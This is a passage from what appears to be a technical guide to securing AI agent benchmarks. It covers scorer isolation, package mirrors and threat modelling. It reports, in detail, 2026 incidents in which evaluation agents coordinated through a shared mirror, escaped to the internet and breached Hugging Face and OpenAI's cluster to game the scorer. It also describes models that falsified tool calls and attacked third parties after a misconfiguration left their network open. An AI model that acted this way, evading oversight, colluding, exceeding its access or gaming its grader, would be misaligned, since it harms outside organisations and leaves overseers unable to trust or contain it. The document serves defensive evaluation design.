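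Zero here means that BenchJack found no further exploit. Claude Code both attacked and repaired the benchmarks, so the attacks and repairs may have had the same blind spots. OSWorld's scorer also gets its evidence through a machine that the agent can control, and a stronger auditor might still find a way to exploit that. Maintainers who repair a benchmark this way should check that it still accepts correct solutions, and give it a new version number so that nobody compares its scores with the old ones.

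### The 30 questions

Wang and colleagues condensed what they learned into the Agent-Eval Checklist, 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups. They recommend using it both while designing a benchmark and before releasing it.

| Group | Questions | What the benchmark's developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 6 | Run the scorer outside the agent's container or virtual machine. Keep reference answers and grading criteria out of the agent's file system. Make scoring files read-only. Copy artifacts out before inspecting them. Verify the scoring scripts before running them. If the agent and scorer must share an environment, separate them with operating system permissions. |
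| Input handling | 4 | Never execute the agent's text as code. Use proper parsers for structured data. If the scorer must evaluate expressions, use a restricted interpreter without file access. Check the agent's output against an expected format. |
| Model judges | 5 | Mark clearly where the agent's text begins and ends. Remove or neutralise text that resembles instructions. Have the judge reply in a fixed format. Judge specific claims or actions, not the whole transcript. Compare the verdicts with rule-based checks. |
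| Scoring | 5 | Don't accept short answers on a partial match. Test the scorer's text clean-up with answers that should not match. Keep crashed tasks in the total. Handle commas, currencies and units explicitly. Include hostile inputs in the scorer's own tests. |
| Evaluation logic | 3 | Check the content of answers in every category of task. Confirm that the validation code actually runs. Run an agent that submits nothing. |
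| Permissions | 5 | Grant only what the task needs, and not root by default. Keep the Docker socket and similar controls away from the agent. Limit internet access to necessary hosts. Share host folders read-only where possible. Review permissions for each task. |
| Adversarial testing | 2 | Review each of the scorer's inputs as if the agent controlled it. Attack the whole process, from setup to scoring. |

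The agent that submits nothing is probably the most useful one on the list for the effort involved. It takes almost no work to write, and any task on which it scores above zero has a fault in its evaluation logic. It can't reveal flaws that appear only when an agent does something, so a task that passes this test still needs others.

A yes-or-no answer can also hide a weakness. The web shop's evaluator could truthfully report that the scorer runs outside the agent's container, even if the scorer reads refund totals from a database the agent can reset. Someone checking the file system for reference answers could easily look for an answer file and forget the version history. The question of who controls each input is harder to answer, but answering it would reveal both weaknesses.

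Developers must go through the questions again for every new benchmark or revision, so Wang and colleagues automated the process with BenchJack. They also released BenchJack as instructions that an ordinary coding agent can follow without the rest of the tool.

### Harbor's separate verifier

The first item on the checklist is to run the scorer outside the agent's environment. Harbor, which calls the scorer a verifier, now supports this. With a shared verifier, the test script instead runs in the agent's container and has access to the agent's files, tools it installed and its environment variables. Harbor's *Overview* explains that the script has to write the score to a file in that environment, and Harbor then reads the file.

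FrontierSWE, which runs on Harbor, illustrates the risk. Its agent and verifier run one after the other in the same sandbox, and Wang and colleagues found that the agent could write to the folder from which Harbor reads the score. The score could therefore come from a file the agent had left there or from a scorer whose environment the agent had changed.

On 15 May 2026, Harbor introduced separate verifiers, which run in their own sandbox. Task developers have to build the test script into the verifier's image, because Harbor doesn't copy it in during the run. The agent's sandbox never contains the tests, so the agent can't read private grading code. It also can't leave anything in the folder where the verifier writes the score.

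Harbor copies over the contents of one designated folder, where the agent puts files for grading, and any other artifacts the task lists. Each file keeps the path it had in the agent's sandbox. Harbor copies the agent's logs only if the task lists them, which is useful when the verifier needs to grade how the agent worked. But if the agent program is installed in the sandbox, those logs come from a place the agent may control.

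#### What the evaluator gains and loses

Harbor (2026) presents the second sandbox as an additional security boundary with practical benefits. The verifier can have its own software, memory and processors, and can use a different operating system. Developers can install its software in advance, which avoids failed downloads during scoring, and the evaluator can turn off the verifier's internet access.

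The main drawback is that the verifier receives only files, so it can't examine running processes or the rest of the container's state. If the task is to fix the web shop's code, this matters little, because the verifier can start the shop itself. If the task is to get a crashed shop running again and keep it running, the most important evidence disappears when Harbor shuts down the agent's sandbox.

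Harbor can run a command in the agent's container after the agent finishes, for example to check whether the shop responds, and save the output as an artifact. But Harbor warns that the agent fully controlled this environment, and that task authors should never use such output for anything the agent might want to falsify.

Developers also have to anticipate everything the verifier will need. Suppose the agent fixes the refund bug by adding a new configuration file outside the listed folders. The repair works in the agent's sandbox, but the tests fail because the file never reaches the verifier. Limiting the verifier to the listed folders can therefore cause a false failure, even though it helps prevent false passes. Telling the agent exactly which folders will reach the verifier makes such a failure less likely.

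#### Evidence from other containers

The web shop's database could run in its own container, which Harbor calls a sidecar. Harbor can export the database to a file in the sidecar and pass that file to the verifier. It stops the agent's container first, so that any processes the agent left running can't change the orders during the export.

Harbor treats this evidence as trustworthy as long as the agent could not execute code in the sidecar. Task authors need a stricter condition if the sidecar has an admin interface, because the agent could use that interface to reset the orders without executing code there.

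In a multi-step task, Harbor has to keep the agent's container running between steps, so the final step is the only one where it can stop the container before collecting evidence. Harbor advises putting any check that an agent might try to influence in that step. If artifacts from two containers have the same path, Harbor keeps the one it collected first and skips the other with a warning. An evaluator who misses the warning could score a run without part of the evidence.

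#### Defaults and differences between frameworks

Tasks had to opt in to separate verifiers when Harbor announced them, and Harbor's documentation still described the shared verifier as the default in September 2026. A newer page, *Environment variables*, has the label "Separate verifier (default)". Harbor may have changed the default since, or the label may refer only to how the page displays its examples. Setting the mode explicitly in every task is safest, and it also protects tasks from later changes to the default.

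Whether the verifier shares the agent's sandbox affects secrets as well as scores. Harbor adds the verifier's own variables only while the verifier is running, but they still enter a sandbox the agent has used unless the verifier has a separate one. Variables that the task sets for the general environment reach the agent in either mode, so a key meant only for the verifier shouldn't be set there. Harbor also recommends keeping sandbox provider credentials in its own process, outside both sandboxes.

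Other software can run tasks in Harbor's format, and the protection then depends on that software. The evaluation library from the AI company Prime Intellect supports separate grading of Harbor tasks and also stops the agent's container before collecting evidence from sidecars. By default, it limits the total size of the artifacts from each attempt to 32 MiB. That is plenty for the web shop's source code but too little for many trained models, so evaluators have to raise the limit for machine learning tasks.

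An earlier version of Prime Intellect's documentation listed the choice between shared and separate verifiers as a Harbor feature that the library still lacked. A task's author could therefore have asked for a separate verifier and not received one. Before comparing scores from two frameworks, an evaluator should check where each one ran the scorer.

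## Package mirrors and other services shared between runs

A scorer with its own sandbox may still get its software from the same server as the agent's sandbox and every other run on the platform. Evaluators share these servers because sandboxes without internet access still need software. In 2026, one such server gave agents at OpenAI a way to exchange messages and reach the internet. Agents later used it to gain control of part of OpenAI's infrastructure.

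### Why an offline sandbox needs packages

Suppose the web shop's refund bug comes from an outdated library for rounding currency. A programmer would download the current version from a public registry such as PyPI. An agent in a sandbox with no network can't, so it writes a clumsy workaround or fails, and its score partly reflects the missing download. The evaluator could put the new library in the sandbox's image beforehand, but would have to guess which packages every agent will need. Including this library would also reveal the fix.

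A package mirror is a server on the evaluator's network that supplies copies of public packages. Some mirrors hold only what an administrator has loaded. Others are caching proxies, which fetch a missing package from the public registry when a sandbox requests it and keep a copy for later use. A web cache does the same for web pages. Caching proxies need little upkeep, and the sandbox never connects directly to the internet.

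### Direct and transitive connections

A sandbox has a direct connection to a destination if it can contact that destination itself. It has a transitive connection if it can contact a service that can relay data between them and can get the service to do so. A firewall rule that lets the web shop's sandbox connect only to the mirror controls its direct connections, but the agent may still be able to read a web page by getting the mirror to fetch it.

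A shared mirror can indirectly connect a sandbox to other systems, including other runs and the internet. If 1,000 sandboxes can each contact only the mirror, no two are directly connected, but all 499,500 pairs can exchange data if agents can leave something on the mirror for others to see. A mirror that acts as a caching proxy can also provide a path to the internet, because it needs outside access to fetch packages.

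The mirror can also give an agent a way into the evaluator's own systems. It runs on the evaluator's machines, often with its own credentials, and other programs install packages from it. An agent that takes over the mirror could change the software that a target or scorer later runs.

### How OpenAI had set up its mirror

The fullest account of the 2026 incident is OpenAI's technical report, published that August. OpenAI's research platform gave each training or evaluation run its own containers and controlled their network access separately. Containers installed packages through internal mirrors, including a self-hosted copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package server. Some workloads could also read web pages through a service called WebCache, under centrally enforced rules. OpenAI wanted to allow package installation while limiting and monitoring what models did on the network.

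In its first public statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated". This was fair in that the sandboxes in the cyber evaluation had no direct connection to the internet. But every sandbox could send requests to Artifactory, which had outside access.

Many workloads also used the same Artifactory credential. OpenAI had provided it so that agents could get packages, but agents could also use it to store files. Installing a package requires only read access, so the credential gave agents the ability to change what the mirror held, which belongs on the control plane. The mirror also can't use a shared credential to tell runs apart, and the operator can't revoke it for one run without cutting off the rest.

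### From a request for a file to an outage

The earliest file that OpenAI has found from an agent on this mirror dates from April 20. The message board began in training runs in May, after agents received tasks they couldn't complete. On May 8, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open. It tried to get Artifactory to reach outside resources and failed, but its attempt left a file on the server. On May 12, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't access. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note on Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to add their own, and no agent needed a vulnerability to do any of this.

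By May 26, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the message board. That same day, other agents reached the internet through WebCache, so Artifactory was not the only indirect path. These agents found exposed access tokens for Hugging Face, used them to create a repository there, and set up a small relay for web requests. OpenAI has no evidence linking this activity to the later attack on Hugging Face.

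Two accounts that rely on the same conference talk differ on which model found the May flaw. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) says it was an internal research model that OpenAI had been testing since May 7 and that later took part in the attack. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) says OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model on June 11, and that this model could read messages left by earlier models. OpenAI's technical report confirms that the agents behind the July message board came from a model trained while the earlier board and the internet route existed.

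The June events happened during ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which the agent has to turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack on a target and recover a flag. On June 26, agents with ordinary access to Artifactory exploited another unknown flaw in it to gain administrator access. They created lasting accounts and installed plug-ins that let them run commands on the server. Their activity overloaded Artifactory, which went down late on July 4.

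On July 5, responders found the unauthorised changes, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server came online early on July 6. OpenAI stopped giving new workloads the shared credential, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests agents could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

### The route to Hugging Face

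Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. That day they also made a new message board by creating folders in the mirror's cache and using the folder names as messages, since they could no longer store files with the shared credential. This took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

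On July 9, two agents independently gained root access on the virtual machines around their sandboxes. One of them then tried to connect directly to the internet, and OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. The agent instead connected indirectly, through Artifactory, so the block did not contain it.

The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host material related to their tasks. On July 10, one found 14 users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. Early on July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose some of its files, including production credentials. By that afternoon, agents could run commands on the servers. They went from code execution in a single container to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

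By July 13, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained root access on at least one production machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on other services, one as a relay and another to store data.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules for what could run on its clusters. When it published the disclosure on July 16, it didn't know whose agents had attacked it.

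### A substituted target and access to the cluster

Artifactory also cached container images, including those used for targets. Starting on July 9, an agent got it to store an image that the agent or others working with it controlled, under the name of a trusted image from CyberGym, a related benchmark. If the harness had then created or restarted the target, it could have run this image, giving the agent control of the system it was supposed to attack. The o1-preview model had to use the container daemon to start a modified copy of its challenge, but here the evaluator's own software would have started the altered container. OpenAI confirmed the substitution and found no evidence that any workload had pulled or run the image.

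On July 13, agents broke into Artifactory again through a new flaw and stole the key Artifactory used to sign administrators' tokens. Six days later, agents exploited a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to get from an Artifactory container to root on the host. In a separate run that day, a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the cache and used it, which once again gave an agent administrator access.

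From there, agents gained full administrative rights over a Kubernetes cluster. Willison notes that service accounts with too many permissions helped them do this. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. They also created load balancers, which direct incoming traffic to servers and could have exposed some internal systems to the internet. One agent took over the connection points of a live challenge container in the evaluation.

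| Interface the agents could reach | Authority it gave them | Consequence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifactory, with the shared credential | Storing files | A message board from May | OpenAI removed the credential on July 5–6 |
| Artifactory's cache, with install permissions | Creating folders with chosen names | A new message board from July 8 | OpenAI removed Artifactory from the platform |
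| Artifactory's fetching functions | Sending requests to outside hosts, through a flaw | Internet access in May and again in July | OpenAI blocked some functions, then removed Artifactory |
| Artifactory's admin functions | Running commands on the server, through flaws | The July outage and later access to the cluster | OpenAI rebuilt the server, then the cluster |
| The image cache | Replacing a trusted image, through a flaw | An altered target, which no workload is known to have run | OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog and removed Artifactory |

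### Which alerts fired, and what responders decided

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no containment at this point |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool detected a sweep of network ports | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
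| July 5 | An alert followed the Artifactory outage | Responders found the administrator-level compromise and rebuilt the server |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool detected unusual identity-related requests linked to Artifactory | Responders traced them to ExploitGym and began stopping its runs |

The June 27 decision is the hardest to defend. Responders already knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The decision came the day after agents had become administrators and a week before the outage. But a port sweep during a hacking evaluation looks much like the behaviour the evaluation is supposed to produce, so an alert like this is harder to interpret there than elsewhere.

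In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. They therefore treated the incident mainly as a compromised server, and evaluations resumed with agents that would look for each other again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

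The alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19. Agents were reading stored secrets by 14:43 and had root on the underlying machine by 15:59. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. The monitoring had worked, but much of that day's damage happened after the alert. To stop the run immediately, responders would have had to halt it before they understood it.

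No OpenAI alert revealed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of its role about a week later. On July 17, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

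### What METR and Redwood found on the message board

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym after the rebuild. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board between July 8 and 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released publicly.

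Artifactory does not hide its users' activity from one another, so even before anyone left a message, agents could see which packages others were fetching. The agent that started the main board was stuck on a task it considered impossible. It noticed the other agents' activity and used a folder name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages.

Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had said in July that they were seeking test solutions there, but within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They believed, from reading the ExploitGym paper, that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They put most of their effort into getting past this check, by replacing targets, tampering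 with the records of their actions or interfering with the scorer.

OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no such check. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had generated, so a mistaken belief about the scorer led to much of the attack. This serious scoring flaw didn't depend on Artifactory. Closing the route to the internet would have protected Hugging Face, but an agent that could generate the flag could still have gotten a false score.

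The message board let agents do things that none could have done alone. An agent normally can't learn how the scorer works by submitting an answer, because submitting ends its run. Some agents near the end of their budgets therefore left programs behind to observe the scoring process and report to the board. These experiments could make an agent fail its own task, and only the other agents benefited. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active.

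Agents generally recognised that the attack was outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they tended to help their peers. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. These agents had already joined an unauthorised board, so the figure does not estimate how many agents would attack a company if given the chance.

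### The role of unsolved tasks

In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These tasks were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Dividing each group's share of the discussion by its number of tasks gives:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the board.

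Some of these tasks were probably impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. No model had solved 22% of the targets, a smaller share, so models may have exploited some of the others through a different vulnerability or route. OpenAI also gave some agents far larger budgets than its customers can use, and agents that could work longer were more likely to join the board.

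The unsolved tasks help explain why agents looked for another way, but many had also learned to do so in training. OpenAI found that the internal model increasingly probed its surroundings during one of its training runs. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, which the interface could not set. The agent found that its browser had root privileges, used them to change the time, and received a reward. Removing impossible tasks from ExploitGym would therefore have given these agents less reason to look for another way, but they would still have had the habit of doing so.

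### Limits of the outside investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. The investigators did not examine the May training runs, the events of July 19, the security controls or OpenAI's response, and they did not check OpenAI's technical report. Much of the chronology before and after the Hugging Face attack therefore depends on OpenAI's account. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

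The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors and sometimes described other agents' conduct too charitably, and the investigators could not rule out deliberate deception. The investigators also could not query the internal research model, because OpenAI had shut it down.

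The data covered a bit over 90% of the relevant agents' activity, and about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified as small tests. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained the ability to alter it, but the investigators think major changes are unlikely. These problems cast little doubt on the scale of the message board, which the investigators could check against both messages and transcripts. Their account of the agents' motives is less certain because it depends more on the AI analysis, although many agents stated the same aim in their reasoning.

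### OpenAI's repairs

On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the research containers off from Artifactory, which it later removed from the platform. It required every workload there to run in a microVM and at first denied all outbound traffic. It also deleted private links to WebCache and blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers.

The new design bars high-risk workloads from direct or transitive internet access. For specific workflows, they may use a service that supplies cached internet content. Other research workloads can get live pages through that service only with case-by-case approval. High-risk code runs in virtual machines behind two layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. Further controls are meant to prevent workloads, or services an agent has taken over, from changing their own network boundaries. OpenAI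 also changed its rules for monitoring and escalation.

Of these repairs, the virtual machines would probably have made the least difference in July. Two agents had already gained root on the virtual machines around their sandboxes, and one of them still needed Artifactory to reach the internet. The kernel attack of July 19 began in an Artifactory container, so stronger isolation of the agents' sandboxes would not have contained it. Removing Artifactory closed both the route to the internet and the route used in the kernel attack.

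Workloads also shouldn't be able to alter the boundaries around them. On July 19, agents with administrative credentials could change the boundary by creating new routes into OpenAI's network. A second layer of isolation would not have helped much if the same credentials could change both layers. Each layer needs its own administrator credentials, kept where neither the sandboxes nor the shared services can reach them.

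The cached internet service is still shared between runs. Agents first noticed each other on Artifactory by seeing what other runs had requested, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether the cache also makes requests visible across runs. If the cache never fetched live pages for high-risk workloads, those runs couldn't reach the internet through it, but they might still be able to communicate with each other.

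### Should an agent have any outbound path?

OpenHands, which sells a platform for coding agents, calls OpenAI's use of a proxy a reasonable engineering decision but a wrong one in *Agent Sandboxing*. It argues that the safest sandbox has no outbound path, even through a proxy. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) also blames OpenAI's design, which isolated the agents from each other but let all of them reach one component with network access.

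Horatau is right about the message boards, which didn't depend on an unknown flaw. He goes too far in treating the incident as a security failure rather than a result about AI capability. The agents repeatedly found flaws in Artifactory that its developer didn't know about, and a design that had worked for weaker models was no longer adequate. OpenAI can fairly say it hadn't anticipated this in May, but it had much less excuse after June 27.

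OpenHands recommends an internal package registry, such as Artifactory. This resembles the arrangement it criticises, but the registry would hold only selected packages and, with strict firewall rules, would have no route to the internet. An agent that compromised it could still use it to contact other runs or attack the cluster, as agents did at OpenAI. OpenHands's claim that such an agent fails but does not escape is therefore too optimistic.

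JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) praises OpenAI for running a fully patched system within two days of the first security event. Fast patches protect other customers, but they didn't contain these agents, which were back on the internet two days after the rebuild. For evaluators, JFrog's more useful advice is to assume that agents will find and use any resource they can reach.

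The case for some access is that agents need realistic environments. OpenAI allowed packages and browsing because some workloads required them, and a coding agent that can't install a library isn't doing programmers' normal work. Cutting off the network can also backfire. In May, the agents started probing Artifactory because their tasks depended on files they couldn't get. An evaluator who removes access without checking that each task can still be solved will leave more agents stuck, with more reason to look for a way out.

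Evaluators have several options between an open proxy and an empty sandbox:

| Arrangement | Path between runs | Path to the internet | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages built into the image | None through a package service | None through a package service | The agent can't install anything the evaluator didn't foresee |
| A separate preloaded mirror for each run | None, if the evaluator discards it afterwards | None, if the mirror has no outbound access | More storage and slower starts |
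| One preloaded, read-only mirror for all runs | Possible through a flaw or visible activity | None, if the mirror has no outbound access | Someone has to keep the collection current |
| One caching proxy for all runs | Likely, unless the proxy separates its users | Possible through a flaw or permissive settings | Little upkeep, but the greatest exposure |

For tests of hacking ability with safeguards switched off, the critics have the better argument. The agent is looking for vulnerabilities anyway, and most tasks need a known set of tools that the evaluator can supply in advance. A separate preloaded mirror for each run gives the agent a choice of packages without connecting it to other runs. The evaluator still has to make sure the mirror can't access the cluster's credentials, because the agent may take over the mirror.

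For routine coding tasks, banning every proxy would do more harm than good. A shared mirror is defensible for these tasks if agents have read-only access, each run has its own short-lived credential, and the mirror can contact only the package registries it needs. The evaluator should also be able to shut off the mirror without stopping the rest of the platform, since responders may hesitate to cut off a service that every run depends on.

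## Threat modelling and checking the boundary before, during and after a run

OpenAI gave its agents a package mirror so they could install software, and the agents used it to send messages and reach the internet. Threat modelling is a way to look for such uses before a run. The evaluator lists the parts of the harness, assumes the agent is hostile, and works out what each part would let the agent do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) puts threat modelling first among its key actions for organisations that test the hacking abilities of AI agents.

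### Four lists and an assumption

The evaluator starts by listing assets, interfaces, identities and data flows. Assets are the things worth protecting, which for the web shop test include the expected refunds, the score, the log, the model key and the server. They also include other people's computers, which evaluators can easily forget because they don't own them. Interfaces are the points where one program can send something to another, such as the database's network port. Identities are the accounts, keys and tokens that programs use. Data flows are the routes information takes, including those from the sandbox back to the evaluator's own software.

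The evaluator assumes that the agent has full control of its sandbox. Zheng and colleagues make this assumption in BenchShield, where the adversary is the agent and any untrusted code it runs. This adversary can issue any command, adapt to feedback and exploit mistakes in the task's own code. The assumption means the evaluator doesn't have to guess a model's motives, because it covers both an agent that is only exploring and one that is trying to cheat.

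Every threat model also has to assume that some components are trustworthy. Zheng and colleagues trust the evaluation host, and rely on the operating system and container runtime to enforce the controls they report. Those assumptions are reasonable for a coding benchmark, but they would have been too generous for OpenAI's hacking tests, where agents gained root on the virtual machines containing their sandboxes.

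For such tests, *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) recommends a second boundary around the whole evaluation, enforced independently of the sandbox. The monitor and the records sit between the two boundaries. An agent that breaks out of the sandbox is then still inside the evaluator's environment, but closer to the monitor and the records, so these need their own protection. Lu adds that agents that help run the evaluation, for example by preparing tasks or reviewing results, deserve no more trust than the agent under test.

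### A threat model for the web shop

In the invented harness below, the agent loop runs outside the sandbox and the scorer has its own container. One package mirror serves all runs, and researchers read the logs in a web browser.

| Interface | Identity behind it | What it could allow | Asset at risk | Check before a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container daemon | Root on the server | Changing containers, reading host files | Server, answers, logs | Try to connect from inside a sandbox. The connection should fail. |
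| Model connection | The evaluator's model account | Calls to other models | Model budget, validity of the score | Request a model the task doesn't use. The proxy should refuse. |
| Shop database | The shop's login | Resetting the orders | Evidence for the scorer | Request a reset with the shop's login. The database should refuse. |
| Package mirror | A read-only credential for this run | Messages to other runs | Other runs' results | Try to store a file. The mirror should refuse. |
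| Outbound network | None needed | Contact with real organisations | Other people's systems | From a sandbox, contact an internet server the evaluator owns. The server should record nothing. |
| Cloud metadata service | The server's cloud account | Use of the server's cloud permissions | Stored logs | Request metadata from inside a sandbox. Nothing should answer. |
| Artifact folder | The harness's file collector | Sending the scorer an unexpected file | Score | Leave a file that breaks the size limit. The collector should reject it. |
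| Scorer | The scorer's own account | Influencing the tests through submitted code | Score | Submit the shop unchanged. The score should be zero. |
| Log viewer | The researcher's login | Running a script in the researcher's browser | The researcher's account | Log some harmless web formatting. The viewer should show it as plain text. |
| Log importer | Write access to the results database | Changing other runs' results | All scores | Import a damaged log into a test copy. The importer should reject it. |
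| Stop control | The operator's account | Work that continues after a stop | All of the above | Schedule a harmless job, then stop the run. The job should never start. |

Most of these checks pass when an attempt is refused, which can happen for the wrong reason. If the daemon is down during the check, the connection fails even if the sandbox has an open route to it. The evaluator should repeat the attempt from somewhere it should succeed, such as the harness's own account.

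The control's own report is also weak evidence. Lu recommends an independent verifier, which might examine a separately collected network trace to see whether a firewall blocked a test connection. The verifier repeats its checks whenever a change to the environment could affect the control. Lu points out that this is feasible even with a very capable agent, because checking whether a network is closed is much easier than solving the agent's task. Some safety properties are harder to check. For instance, no simple test could establish that the mirror contains no unknown flaw.

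Each row needs at least one check, but one may not be enough. The mirror in the table could block file storage and still let agents leave messages in folder names, as they did at OpenAI. Weaknesses in different rows can also combine. OpenAI warns that agents can join vulnerabilities, credentials and permissions into attack paths that nobody sees when assessing each weakness separately. After filling in the table, the evaluator should check where else each identity works. For example, if the log importer and the scorer share a database account, a flaw in one exposes the other.

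### Programs that read what the agent wrote

Evaluators can easily overlook the log viewer and the importer because both usually run after the agent has stopped. But they process text and files from the agent, often with more permissions than the agent had. A viewer that displays logs as web pages might execute a script the agent printed, and the script would run under the researcher's login.

A dataset made a Hugging Face server disclose its credentials, which shows how much damage a file reader can do. An evaluator's importer does similar work when it opens artifacts and logs.

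Some agents target the software that reads their output. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to inject code into the evaluator's container or print text designed to mislead the grader. It saw little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. Attacks on the software are therefore a more urgent concern than attempts to deceive reviewers, at least for these models.

The evaluator can run importers in their own sandbox, with no network access and only the credentials the import needs. The viewer should show everything from the agent as plain text, and the harness should keep the original file in case the importer changes or drops something. The importers and viewer also need security updates, so the evaluator should follow the advisories their developers publish.

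### Can an agent pass without the skill?

A sealed harness can still give false scores if the task has a shortcut. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist sets out two criteria that address this. Task validity means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the capability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means the scorer reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang apply both criteria to their own benchmark of web hacking tasks.

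One group of CVE-Bench tasks asks the agent to make a vulnerable web application send a request to a forbidden server. The original scorer checked only whether that server had received a request. In pilot runs, which the checklist recommends, an agent based on GPT-4o kept succeeding at a fairly complex task of this kind. The researchers found that the agent had contacted the server directly over the Docker network. In version 2.0, the server accepts traffic only from the web application. The change affected three tasks, and agents' success rates fell by up to 10%.

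The agent could reach the forbidden server, which could award a pass. The flaw came to light when a fairly weak model passed a hard task, a warning sign that is easy to look for in any pilot.

The other main fix affected nine tasks in which the agent extracts data by making the database pause. The scorer used to search the database's log for an instruction to pause and gave credit even if the database never executed it. Agents now have to retrieve data from a particular column, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%. Zhu and colleagues describe this as preventing cheating, but the new rule is also harder to satisfy. An agent that made the database pause but failed to get the data would have passed before and now fails, so false passes may not account for the whole drop.

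Version 2.0 also corrects two tasks that treated a failed login as a success, and one that left an administrator's page open without a password. It no longer hard-codes its secrets, which could end up in a new model's training data. Instead, the containers generate them at startup from a configurable seed. The evaluator should choose a new seed and keep it out of the sandbox, because an agent that can predict the secret can pass without hacking anything. Agents at OpenAI worked out ExploitGym's flags in a similar way.

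CAISI's work on cheating suggests another pilot, in which an evaluator runs a sample of tasks with and without internet access. According to NIST, the evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and their performance fell by about 15% when the company blocked Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks. A drop doesn't prove cheating, since the models may also have lost legitimate help, but the evaluator can use it to choose which transcripts to read.

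Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, so that models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. A few impossible tasks would make a good pilot, but only in a sealed environment, given how OpenAI's agents reacted to impossible tasks.

### A closed network that nobody had tested

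Anthropic's incidents show what can happen when an evaluator trusts a description of the boundary. A partner company, Irregular, built all the environments involved. The prompts were wrong about internet access because the two companies had misunderstood each other, and a misconfiguration left the connection open. Neither noticed until July 2026, although the earliest known incident happened in January.

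Each time, the exposed interface was an ordinary outbound connection. It gave the models no special authority, but they could use it to attack any system on the internet.

| Model | What led it outside | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It couldn't abort its task | It broke into third parties' systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It had trouble reaching its target, and a real company had the same name | It took credentials and user data, and deleted records |
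| Claude Mythos 5 | A document in the exercise named a software package that didn't exist | It published a malicious package and entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | It couldn't reach its target and scanned about 9,000 others | It broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped |

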